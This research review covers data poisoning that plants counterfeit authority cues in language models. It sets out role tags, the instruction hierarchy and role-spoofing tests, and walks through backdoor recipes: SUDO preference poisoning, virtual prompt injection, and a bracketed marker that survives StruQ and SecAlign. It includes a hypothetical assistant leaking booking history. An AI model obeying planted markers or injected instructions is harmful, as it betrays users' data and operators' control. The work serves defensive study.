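# Poisoning Training Data to Plant Counterfeit Authority Cues in Language Models

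## Roles, instructions and poisoned training data: the basics

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns its behaviour from huge amounts of text, most of it written by people the developers don't know. Data poisoning means adding material to that text to change how the finished model behaves. An attacker might use it to change whose instructions the model follows.

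In a hypothetical case, a travel company runs an assistant built on a language model, and a customer asks it to compare three hotels. The assistant opens one hotel's web page, which has what looks like a reference code near the bottom, followed by an instruction to send the customer's booking history to an outside address. The assistant would ordinarily ignore this instruction because web pages have no authority over it. But a year earlier, someone posted documents across the web in which the same code always introduced messages "from the operator", the company that runs the assistant. The model's developer scraped those documents along with billions of others and trained the model on them. As a result, the assistant mistakes the instruction for one from the travel company and sends the booking history.

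### One stream of text, several sources

A person using an assistant sees separate boxes for questions and answers. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software cuts its input. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe it, everything arrives in this one stream: standing instructions, the user's question, earlier replies, fetched web pages, even the model's own reasoning. Role tags divide it up. A role is the labelled source of a stretch of text, and four roles matter most:

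- System text holds the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation.
- User text comes from the person making the request.
- Assistant text is the model's own earlier output.
- Tool text is whatever an outside program returns, such as a search result, a file or a web page.

Role tags grew out of labels that users typed to get answers from early models. Those models continued whatever text they received, so one given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?". Adding labels like "User:" and "Assistant:" made an answer the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced the typed labels with formal tags that software inserts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, specifies that the application sets every message's role and that the model never generates it.

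An outsider therefore cannot control the real tag. But the model has to learn how to respond to the tag, because nothing in its architecture forces it to obey one stretch of tokens and disregard another. Ye and colleagues found that when a text's style and tag conflict, models often go by the style.

### Teaching a model whom to obey

The instruction hierarchy is the ranking of roles that determines whose instruction a model should follow when instructions conflict, together with the training that teaches the model this ranking. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator rights. In their example, an email assistant reads a message from "Bob" that contains an order to forward the whole inbox, and the assistant complies. They proposed ranking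 system text above user text and user text above tool text.

Wallace and colleagues trained the model with two kinds of example. The first kind covered instructions that agree with those ranked above them. They split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks, and the model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. The second kind covered instructions that conflict with those ranked above them. Here the model learned to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction on a web page as belonging to this second group. They tried the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed, but the approach is still in use.

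A more recent version comes from Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI. It has four ranks: system, for the company's own messages; developer, for whoever builds the application; user; and tool. The rule for resolving conflicts is exact. Start with the set of all possible replies, B₀, and go down the ranks in order. The instructions at rank i permit some set of replies, Cᵢ. If any reply still in play also lies in Cᵢ, keep only the overlap:

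Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ

If the overlap is empty, rank i has no effect, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. For example, if the travel company's standing instructions forbid sharing customer data, no reply can follow both them and the hotel page's instructions, so the model ignores the page's instructions.

Guo and colleagues taught the rule by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. A second model wrote new attacks during training, and a short program checked whether each reply followed the higher-ranked instruction. Across 16 benchmarks, the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

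Read literally, this rule lets a web page's instruction count whenever it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. The *Model Spec* is stricter. It gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default, so any instruction inside them is only information to consider. But a higher-ranked source can delegate authority to them. This exception is necessary because a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature, for example, presumably wants it to follow the project's README file. The model therefore still has to judge which low-ranked text someone meant it to follow, and a planted cue would corrupt that judgement.

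*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that, besides deliberate training, ordinary training data reinforces the ranking by accident, since in chat logs and records of agents at work the model nearly always does what the privileged roles ask. If a model learns whom to obey partly from such patterns, anyone who can add patterns to the data might be able to teach it to obey a new authority. Only experiments can show how far this is true.

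An authority cue is any feature of a text, such as a tag, marker, phrase, name or style, that makes a model treat the text as coming from a source entitled to give orders. Role tags are the official authority cues.

### Who can reach the training data

Developers train a model in stages, and different people can access each one. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text drawn mostly from the web. It can then continue almost any document but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example requests paired with the desired responses, preference training on pairs of responses with one marked as better, and reinforcement learning.

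Anyone who can post on the web has some chance of getting text into a model's pretraining data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can only do what an ordinary website visitor can, such as leave comments, but who can use software to post them. This attacker never sees the developer's data, code or model, and cannot choose which pages end up in the corpus. For a comment to get in, the website has to accept it, the crawler has to capture it, and the developer's filters have to let it through.

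In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is also an outsider who does not know the model's design or even the format of its role tags. Such an attacker cannot count on copying the real tags to forge authority, and may do better to invent a cue and teach it to the model.

Post-training data is harder to reach because developers usually curate it in private, but some of it comes from outside. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, describe two ways an attacker could contribute poisoned data. The attacker could assemble a large, useful dataset, poison a small part of it, and upload it to a sharing site such as Hugging Face. Or they could sign on as a labeller when a developer outsources annotation, and mix poisoned examples with clean ones.

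An insider needs neither trick. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers, notes that insiders already have legitimate access to data and systems. Its most relevant case offers only thin evidence. A Chinese news source, cited by Reuters, reported that an intern had allegedly sabotaged a company's model training by altering code, which bears more on access than on data. Under the definitions in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, by Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), this would count as model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training procedure, rather than data poisoning, where the attacker changes only the data.

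One type of attacker may hold several of these positions. The likely attackers that Banerjee and Aarne (2026) name in *AI Integrity* are nation-states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A state, for example, could post on the web, contribute a dataset or recruit an employee, so an attacker's access is more useful than its identity for judging an attack.

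### Backdoors, with numbers

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears when a trigger is present and stays hidden otherwise. The trigger can be a string, a style or a situation. The payload is what the model does when the trigger appears.

The poison rate is the attacker's share of the training data, measured in either examples or tokens. If a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples and an attacker supplied 50 of them, the poison rate is 0.5% of examples. If the attacker's examples are 100 tokens each and the rest are 400, the attacker supplied 5,000 of 3,985,000 tokens, and the poison rate is about 0.13% of tokens. Papers use both measures, so a reported rate means little unless the reader knows whether it counts examples or tokens.

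If a tester gives the trained model 200 requests that contain the trigger and it delivers the payload in 170 cases, the attack success rate is 85%. The tester also tries the same 200 requests without the trigger. If the payload appears there as well, the attack is easier to notice and much less useful to the attacker. Fendley and colleagues also list clean performance, which is how closely the poisoned model matches an unpoisoned one on ordinary inputs, and persistence, which is how well the planted behaviour survives later training.

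Success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. In their headline figures, Hu and colleagues count a request as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the payload, reasoning that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times. If the attempts are independent, a model that produces the payload in 1% of attempts would score about 28% on this measure (1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28).

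### What makes an authority cue counterfeit

A counterfeit authority cue is a backdoor trigger that makes a model obey whatever instruction comes with it, including instructions the attacker thinks up long after training. The attacker, not the developer, taught the model this association through its training data.

The closest published design is Chen and colleagues'. They describe the backdoored model as a function M of its input x. The input holds a legitimate instruction s, and may also hold an injected instruction sʲ wrapped in the trigger:

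M(x) = response to sʲ, if the trigger is present; response to s, otherwise

Here sʲ is a variable. A backdoor with one fixed output would have a constant in its place, such as the same insult or line of code every time. An open-ended payload also changes what the poisoned data looks like. Chen and colleagues' poisoned examples contained only harmless instructions, because they were meant to teach the model to follow any instruction in the marked text. A filter that searches training data for harmful requests would find none in these examples.

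The distinction between learning one fixed action and learning to obey any marked text is not always sharp. Hu and colleagues' backdoor trains the model to produce a single command, which downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker can change what the attack does at any time by rewriting the script. Still, a defender who learns of that command can block it, whereas there is no single command to block when the model will do anything the marked text asks.

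*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a similar attack in which a password removes a model's safety guardrails and makes it comply with the instructions that follow. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places planted behaviours on two scales, one for how broadly they activate and one for how far the model chooses its own actions. A counterfeit authority cue does not fit the second scale well, because the attacker chooses the action when using the cue, rather than leaving it to the training data or the model. The agenda lists "chain-of-command hijacking" among the attacks that researchers have yet to test properly.

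In ordinary prompt injection, such as Bob's email, text from a low-authority source gets a model to follow its instructions. This requires no poisoning. The attacker uses whatever the model already responds to, perhaps an urgent tone or a fake system message like those in Guo and colleagues' tests. Developers can collect such attacks, generate thousands more and train against them. A private cue would not appear in any such collection, so the training would have to generalise to a signal no defender has seen. Chen and colleagues tested whether two forms of hierarchy training generalise in this way.

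To use a private cue, an attacker must reach the model twice, first through the training data and later while the model is in use, by typing the cue as a user or placing it on a page the model will read. In between, the developer may filter the corpus, retrain the model and inspect the result. The seriousness of the threat therefore depends on whether an attacker can plant an open-ended cue of this kind, whether the poison can get into data that a developer will train on, and whether the cue survives later training on clean data. If it does survive, the threat also depends on whether anyone can find the cue in the finished model or trace it back to the text that introduced it.

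## Role probes: how models judge who is speaking

Developers rely on role tags to tell a model who is speaking. Ye and colleagues examined the internals of several models to see whether they use these tags to identify the speaker. If a model instead relies on features that anyone can type into a web page, an attacker can counterfeit a cue more easily.

A model might ignore any order hidden in a web page, whatever its wording, because it identifies the page as tool output, which has no authority. Or it might recognise the order as a type of attack it met in training, such as a request to upload a file of passwords. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorization. An ordinary safety test can't tell them apart, because the model refuses either way. A new kind of attack can reveal the difference, because role perception should still work against it even where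 memorization may fail.

### Building a probe

A model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises the list at every layer of the network. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from these hidden states. Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict which of five roles a token has: system, user, assistant, tool, or the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Developers give this reasoning its own tags, and a model normally acts on the conclusions in it.

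Chat logs would make poor training data for such a probe. User text in a log has user tags and also sounds like a user, so a probe could score well by detecting questions and learn nothing about the tags. The researchers instead took ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in each role's tags in turn. A paragraph about bridge repair, for example, would appear once as system text, once as user text, and so on. Because the words were the same for every role, the probe could learn only how the tags changed the hidden state.

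For a token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe gives a probability for each of the five roles. The score for the model's own reasoning, which the paper calls CoTness after "chain of thought", is

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

Userness and Toolness are the same measure for user and tool text.

### Style against tags

The researchers tested the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had a CoTness of 85%, while the user's text scored 3% and the final answers 5%. So the probes worked on dialogue, even though they had been trained on none. When the researchers removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%, although the probes had learned to detect only tags. They then put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if a user had pasted it in. The reasoning-style text still had a CoTness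 of 85%, and its Userness was only 2%.

One conversation isn't much evidence, so the researchers ran a similar test on four models with 200 real conversations, this time moving user-style text into tool tags. An agent faces the same situation when it reads a web page that contains a command. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never rose above 20%.

Other features can also act like a tag. Plain statements about who wrote a passage shifted its hidden states toward the claimed role. Text near the start of the input scored highest as system text, the score fell steadily later in the input, and inserting system tags made no difference.

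The probe has to divide 100% among five roles, so a high score shows only which role a passage most resembles, and the model may still keep some track of the text's actual status. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes a test that independently varied whether a sentence served as an instruction or as material to work on, and whether it appeared plain or in quotation marks. Probes could read the sentence's function from hidden states, scoring above 0.91 where 0.5 is chance, while a classifier that saw only the formatting scored 0.508. Some information about what a text is for therefore survives a change in formatting, though the model may not act on it.

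### From misreading to obeying

Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion changes behaviour by inserting forged reasoning into user messages and web pages. In the chat version of the test, they sent 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models. Without the forged reasoning, the models complied at most 4% of the time, even when the request came with a standard jailbreak, a prompt written to get round safety training. With the forged reasoning, they complied about 60% of the time on average. The GPT-5 models complied less often than the others, at 17% to 52%.

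The quality of the argument had little effect on whether a forgery worked. Absurd arguments, such as that the model could help make cocaine because the user was wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when the researchers had another model reword the forgeries to remove their characteristic style while keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. The CoTness of the forged text also fell, from 79% to 29%. The models' genuine reasoning averaged 68%, so the original forgeries scored higher on this measure than genuine reasoning did.

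The researchers also tested an agent whose task was to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the instruction fixed and varied the text around it across 212 framings, some of which claimed that the instruction came from the user. Then they sorted 1,000 attempts by the instruction's Userness. The agent leaked the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest band and 70% in the highest. Framings that named the user as the source made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness.

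The rewording test is the better evidence that style causes the confusion, although a rewrite can easily change more than style. In the agent test, a framing that raises Userness might also make the command more persuasive in some other way. But Ye and colleagues found that higher Userness still predicted more leaks when every framing claimed to come from the user. They probed only four models, none larger than 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the leading commercial models may behave differently.

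### CEOs, journals and majorities

Models learn role tags in post-training, but they first train on web text full of people deferring to other people. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two influences. They gave six models of the GPT-4o generation simple tasks with two conflicting instructions, such as to answer in English and to answer in French. When given only one of the instructions, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, they followed the system prompt in only 10% to 46% of replies.

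For three of the models, the researchers then put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different standing: a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a large majority and a minority. The table shows the share of replies that followed the higher-ranked source's instruction, counting only replies that followed exactly one of the two.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
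|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that these social framings influence models more than the system/user distinction does. The social framings score higher in every row. The researchers swapped which instruction went with which source, so a model that ignored the sources would score about 50%. GPT-4o-mini clearly deferred to the higher-status source. Qwen did so only modestly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sided with the intern more often than with the CEO. For those two models, much of the gap comes from how poorly they followed the system prompt.

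The researchers suggest that models learn about social rank during pretraining. If so, ordinary documents can teach a model whom to obey, and a poisoning attack would depend on this. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not test it by varying any model's training data.

Related experiments have mixed results. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, report that two Llama 3.1 models followed the higher-standing source in 42% to 61% of replies, and a system prompt in 4% to 18%. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), researchers used the same trivia question and wrong answer throughout, changing only the description of the answer's source. Models accepted the wrong answer more often when the source sounded more authoritative. But *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that credentials and descriptions of expertise had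 almost no effect, while explicitly telling a model whose judgement to give weight to had a larger effect. An effective cue may therefore have to specify whom to follow, not just sound important.

### Do the newest models still do this?

System prompts have become much harder to override. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark* on conflicts between system and user instructions and between user and tool instructions. GPT 5.4 followed the higher-ranked source in 98.3% of system/user conflicts and 97.2% of user/tool conflicts, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 93.1% and 100%. The averages across all configurations were 84.6% and 69.6%, and one large Qwen 3 model resisted instructions in tool outputs only 5.4% of the time.

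GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does better still. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores of 99.99% on OpenAI's hierarchy tests and 99.79% against instructions hidden in third-party content. On an outside benchmark of curated attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results overturn part of Geng and colleagues' finding, since the best models now reliably put the system prompt above the user. But neither set of tests includes conflicting instructions from a CEO and an intern, so it is still unclear whether social framings sway these models.

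Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are less consistent. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 of them and separated the effect of the real system role from that of a text label. When the operator's policy came first in the input and later instructions conflicted with it, every Qwen model followed the later instructions in most conflicts, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most. On tasks where the model had to choose a tool or a place to write a file, the researchers also sent the same policy as a user message, with a line of text calling it the operator's, which anyone could write. In every configuration, models followed the policy more often in this form than as a genuine system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

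A model can also score well on hierarchy tests, ranking users above web pages, and still mistake part of a web page for the user. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) put fake user messages into tool outputs, imitating the wording and formatting of real ones. GPT-5.4, the top scorer in *IH-Benchmark*, carried out requests from the fake user 47.8% of the time and the same requests from the real user 49.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 obeyed the fake user slightly more often than the real one. The setup favoured the attacker, who could insert any text without a filter altering it, but the results show that the problem Ye and colleagues described persists in much newer models.

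The same experiments suggest that style is only part of the explanation. Misleading wording without fake formatting almost never made Gemini 3.6 Flash misidentify the speaker, but fake formatting around neutral text did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to wording. Edelman and colleagues also used role probes to build a near-perfect detector of such attacks, though *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports mixed accuracy from a similar attempt.

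### Authority as an economical target

An attacker may find it easier to change what a model treats as authoritative than to train the model directly to do what the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker wants the model to favour a particular company. This would be hard to teach as a new disposition, because the model would have to pursue the goal when coding, shopping, doing research and in every other setting, and the poisoned data might have to cover them all. But developers have already trained the model to follow whatever has the highest authority, in any setting. An attacker who changes what counts as authoritative can use that training. The attacker might then need only a small amount of poisoned data, and it need not mention the company, so a filter would have little to find.

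This argument is untested, and there are reasons to doubt it. Safety training may fix which instructions a model treats as authoritative so firmly that a small amount of poisoned data can't change it. This behavior may also be linked to other abilities, so that changing it damages the model. And a crude change would produce a model that openly disobeys its system prompt, which the developer would notice. A trigger would help with the last problem, because the model could follow its real instructions until the trigger appeared.

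Some evidence suggests that changing a model's hidden states can shift how it ranks speakers. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 13% of replies on a set of four conflicts. They raised this to 53% by adding a fixed vector to the model's hidden states as it wrote, without changing the instructions. A data poisoner can't edit hidden states and would have to get a similar effect through training. The right change is also hard to find. Adding the direction that best separated compliance from non-compliance raised the rate only to 16%.

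Models may also lack a single representation of authority for an attacker to redirect. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that models represent conflicts between system and user separately from conflicts between social sources such as a boss and a subordinate. An attacker might therefore teach a model to treat a phrase as if it came from a CEO without changing how the model ranks the system prompt.

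### Why poison a model that imitation can fool?

If models already obey a web page that sounds like the user, an attacker seems to have no reason to spend months seeding documents. This objection is strong for now, because someone who could put arbitrary text into a tool's output would not need a planted cue against the models that Edelman and colleagues tested.

Developers can train against imitations, because an imitation must resemble something the model already trusts, such as a user's phrasing or a role tag. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker that kept producing new injections, which probably explains much of its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attacker would be unlikely to find a secret marker by chance, because the marker doesn't have to resemble anything. Poisoning is also slow, so an attacker has to plan for the defences that will exist in a year or two,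 when today's imitations may no longer work.

This reply assumes that training against known attacks gives little protection against an unknown one. Edelman and colleagues tested a similar assumption by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B to resist one kind of imitation and then trying another. Training against fake formatting gave no protection against misleading wording. Training against misleading wording helped slightly with a few kinds of fake formatting, but not with the format that Qwen models use. In a much smaller model built for the purpose, training against misleading wording made fake formatting more effective.

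If protection barely carries over from one visible imitation to another, it seems unlikely to cover a marker that no defender has seen. Unlike imitation, poisoning also changes the model itself, which these tests don't capture. Ye and colleagues argue that a model with real role perception would resist new attacks whatever their wording, but such a model might learn an exception from poisoned training. Hierarchy training, at least, did not stop a marker planted during fine-tuning from making the model follow the attacker's instructions in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

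## Fine-tuning attacks: a password, a hidden prompt and a marker that outranks the user

Chen and colleagues' marker had two forerunners, both from 2023. In one experiment, a secret word switched off a model's refusals. In the other, a request about a certain topic made the model behave as if someone had added an instruction to it. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, but each achieved part of what a counterfeit authority cue does.

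### A password in the preference labels

On Unix computers, typing "sudo" before a command runs it with an administrator's rights. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to teach a model a word with a similar effect, so that anyone who added "SUDO" to the end of a harmful request would get an answer instead of a refusal.

They poisoned reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training. In this method, people compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices and can then score any reply. The assistant then writes replies to many requests, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

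The attacker in this design is one of the people comparing replies. They write harmful requests that end in the trigger word and always mark the more harmful reply as the better one. If r(p, x) is the reward model's score for reply x to request p, the attacker wants two things to hold:

r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful)

r(p + trigger, safe) < r(p + trigger, harmful)

The reward model learned the trigger from a small share of poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, adding the trigger to some requests and swapping the labels on those comparisons. A clean reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the safer reply in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. When trained with 0.5% of the comparisons (212) poisoned, the model preferred the safer reply in 74.5% of ordinary pairs but only 42.5% of pairs with the trigger.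 With 5% poisoned, it preferred the safer reply in 28.2% of pairs with the trigger.

Changing the assistant itself took about ten times as much poisoned data. In Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only once the attacker had poisoned 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100).

The last step needs more poison because the attacker no longer controls any replies or labels. The assistant writes its own replies, and it can learn the backdoor only if it happens to write something harmful after a triggered request and the reward model scores that reply highly. An assistant that mostly refuses will seldom write such a reply. More poison strengthens the reward model's wrong preference. It also puts more triggered requests into the last step, because the developer in this setup reuses the same requests there. Rando and Tramèr suspect that this kind of training also tolerates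 some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

Two variations fit this explanation. Repeating the last step made 3% poison enough to plant a backdoor, though a weaker one than at 5%. Poisoning only requests about murder also worked at 3%, but the effect hardly spread to other harmful topics.

Reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant, but it also made the trigger work on requests and topics that the model had not seen. The trigger did not generalize this way when Rando and Tramèr used only supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data. Clean reinforcement learning can also help an attacker by strengthening a backdoor that is already there. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), the poisoned fine-tuning examples show an assistant forwarding the user's request to the attacker's server and using the server's reply in its answer.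 Clean reinforcement learning can then strengthen this behavior if the trigger appears often enough in the training requests. Task instructions written in the style of a system prompt were suitable triggers.

SUDO is a limited form of authority. It removes a restriction on what the user may ask for, but it doesn't settle a conflict between two sources, because there is only one instruction. A customer of the travel company could use such a word to get a forbidden answer, but this experiment doesn't show that a hotel's web page could use it to override the customer. Entrants in a public contest later searched for the trigger words in poisoned models of this kind.

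### An instruction nobody typed

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, planted an instruction instead of a permission. Their trigger was a topic, so ordinary users would set it off without knowing. If x is the user's request and p is the attacker's hidden instruction, the poisoned model M should behave as follows:

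M(x) = response to x + p, if x is about the chosen topic; response to x, otherwise

In their main example, the topic was Joe Biden, and the hidden instruction asked for a subtly more negative view of him. If a user asked for an analysis of his health care plan, the model would answer as if the user had also asked for a negative slant.

The hidden instruction never appears in the training data. The researchers had ChatGPT write requests about the topic, then attached the hidden instruction to each request and had another OpenAI model answer it. They deleted the instruction and kept the original request with the slanted answer. A model trained on these pairs has to learn the connection between request and answer from the examples alone.

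They tested this on Alpaca, an early open assistant built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 26% with 26 poisoned examples, to 40% with 52 (0.1% of the data), and to 44.5% with 1% of the data poisoned. Poisoning more of the data did not raise it further, probably because some questions, such as whose vice president Biden was, leave little room for a slant.

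The effect varied by subject. At the same 1% poisoning rate, negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that pretraining included so much text about abortion that the model's answers were harder to change. If so, a made-up marker with no earlier meaning might be especially easy to teach, though they did not test one. They also planted an instruction to insert a harmless line of code into Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to a set of Python problems and 3% of answers to Java ones.

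The planted instruction worked better than the same instruction typed openly. When the researchers added the request for a negative slant to each question, an unpoisoned Alpaca gave negative answers about Biden 11% of the time, a quarter of the poisoned model's rate. The unpoisoned Alpaca was poor at following subtle instructions, whereas the poisoned model had been trained on examples of exactly what to write.

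The mismatch between request and answer also made the attack easier to detect. Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the quality of every training example and discarded those with low ratings. This removed most of the poisoned examples in most of their tests and often restored the model's normal behavior. Telling the trained model to avoid bias had almost no effect on the slanted answers.

Here p is a constant that the attacker chooses before training and can't change afterwards, so each new goal requires new poisoned data. For a counterfeit authority cue, the attacker needs to leave p unspecified during training and choose it later.

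### Teaching a model to obey marked text

Chen and colleagues did this with a marker made of ordinary characters. Their two-case function, set out earlier, has a variable where Yan and colleagues' function has the constant p. The variable stands for whatever instruction the attacker has wrapped in the marker, and the model answers that instruction.

Each poisoned training example contains an ordinary request, then a second, unrelated request with the marker on either side, then the first request again. Both requests are harmless, and the paired response answers only the second. Across many such examples, the only consistent lesson is that the model should follow the text between the markers. Repeating the first request teaches the model to follow the marked request regardless of what comes after it.

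The researchers fine-tuned three pretrained models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, on 100,000 examples from two public datasets, after poisoning a random 2% of the examples (2,000). The marker was a common greeting in brackets, chosen without special design. The poisoning barely affected general ability, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling by at most half a percentage point.

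Poisoning seems to make a model easier to hijack only when the training examples contain two competing requests. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, had earlier poisoned preference data so that models would favour an injected request over the original one. Their examples joined the two requests with a phrase common in ordinary prompt injections, such as a claim that the first task was complete, rather than with a secret marker. They scored attacks from 0 to 1, counting a full success only when the model did the injected task and not the original one. Adding 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones raised the average score against a Llama 3 model from 0.37 to 0.70. But when they copied Rando and Tramèr's method, attaching SUDO to single requests, the model became no easier to hijack.

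Their attack also worked on GPT-4o mini, a commercial model they fine-tuned on poisoned data through Microsoft's service. Its average score rose from 0.40 to 0.60 with one dataset and from 0.52 to 0.69 with another. However, a model poisoned this way is open to anyone's injections, so a developer who runs a standard injection test could notice. A private marker avoids this because a test without the marker shows nothing unusual.

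### The two defences

After planting the marker, Yulin Chen and colleagues trained the models to resist prompt injection, as a careful developer might. They used two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign, both from a group around a different researcher, Sizhe Chen. They could not use OpenAI's hierarchy training because its data is private.

In *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), the application sends the instruction and the data separately. Software joins them with special tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an outsider can't forge the boundary. The model learns to obey only the instruction. At least half of its training examples are ordinary. In the others, the data contains an extra instruction taken from another example, and the correct response ignores it.

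Let x be an input with an injected instruction, yʷ the wanted response, which answers the real instruction, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives response y to input x. StruQ's training minimises

L(StruQ) = −log π(yʷ | x)

averaged over the training examples. This loss, the number that training tries to reduce, falls as the wanted response becomes more likely. It contains no term for the unwanted response, the one that obeys the injection.

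Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that this omission is a weakness. A language model can give an enormous number of possible replies, so making one more likely need not make the reply that the attacker wants much less likely. SecAlign therefore gives the model both the desired response and the unwanted one, yˡ, and trains it to prefer the desired one. No one has to write yˡ, because the injected instruction comes from another training example that already has an answer.

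SecAlign uses a standard method called direct preference optimization. With π₀ as a frozen copy of the model from before this training, the loss for each example is

L(SecAlign) = −log σ( β log [π(yʷ | x) / π₀(yʷ | x)] − β log [π(yˡ | x) / π₀(yˡ | x)] )

The first fraction measures how much more likely the wanted response has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the unwanted one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, scales the two logarithms. At the start both fractions equal 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training lowers the log probability of the unwanted response by 20 and leaves the wanted one unchanged, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the loss falls to about 0.13.

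In a test on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the unwanted response to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without making the wanted response less likely. Both methods stopped nearly all hand-written injections in their original tests. For injections that a computer had optimised for a particular model, the highest attack success rate on Llama3-8B-Instruct was 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign.

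*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports attacks that break both defences without poisoning when the attacker has full access to the model's parameters. An outsider attacking a closed commercial model lacks that access, so a planted marker would still be useful to them.

### The marker against the defences

In the main test, Chen and colleagues gave the models 500 questions, each with a retrieved document meant to help answer it. Each document contained a hidden instruction to output only the address of a phishing site. The table compares the planted marker with the most successful of five ordinary injection methods in each setting.

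| Model | Defence | Best ordinary injection | Planted marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | None | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | StruQ | 25.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 71.2% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 7.0% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 100% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | StruQ | 39.4% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | SecAlign | 0% | 98.2% |

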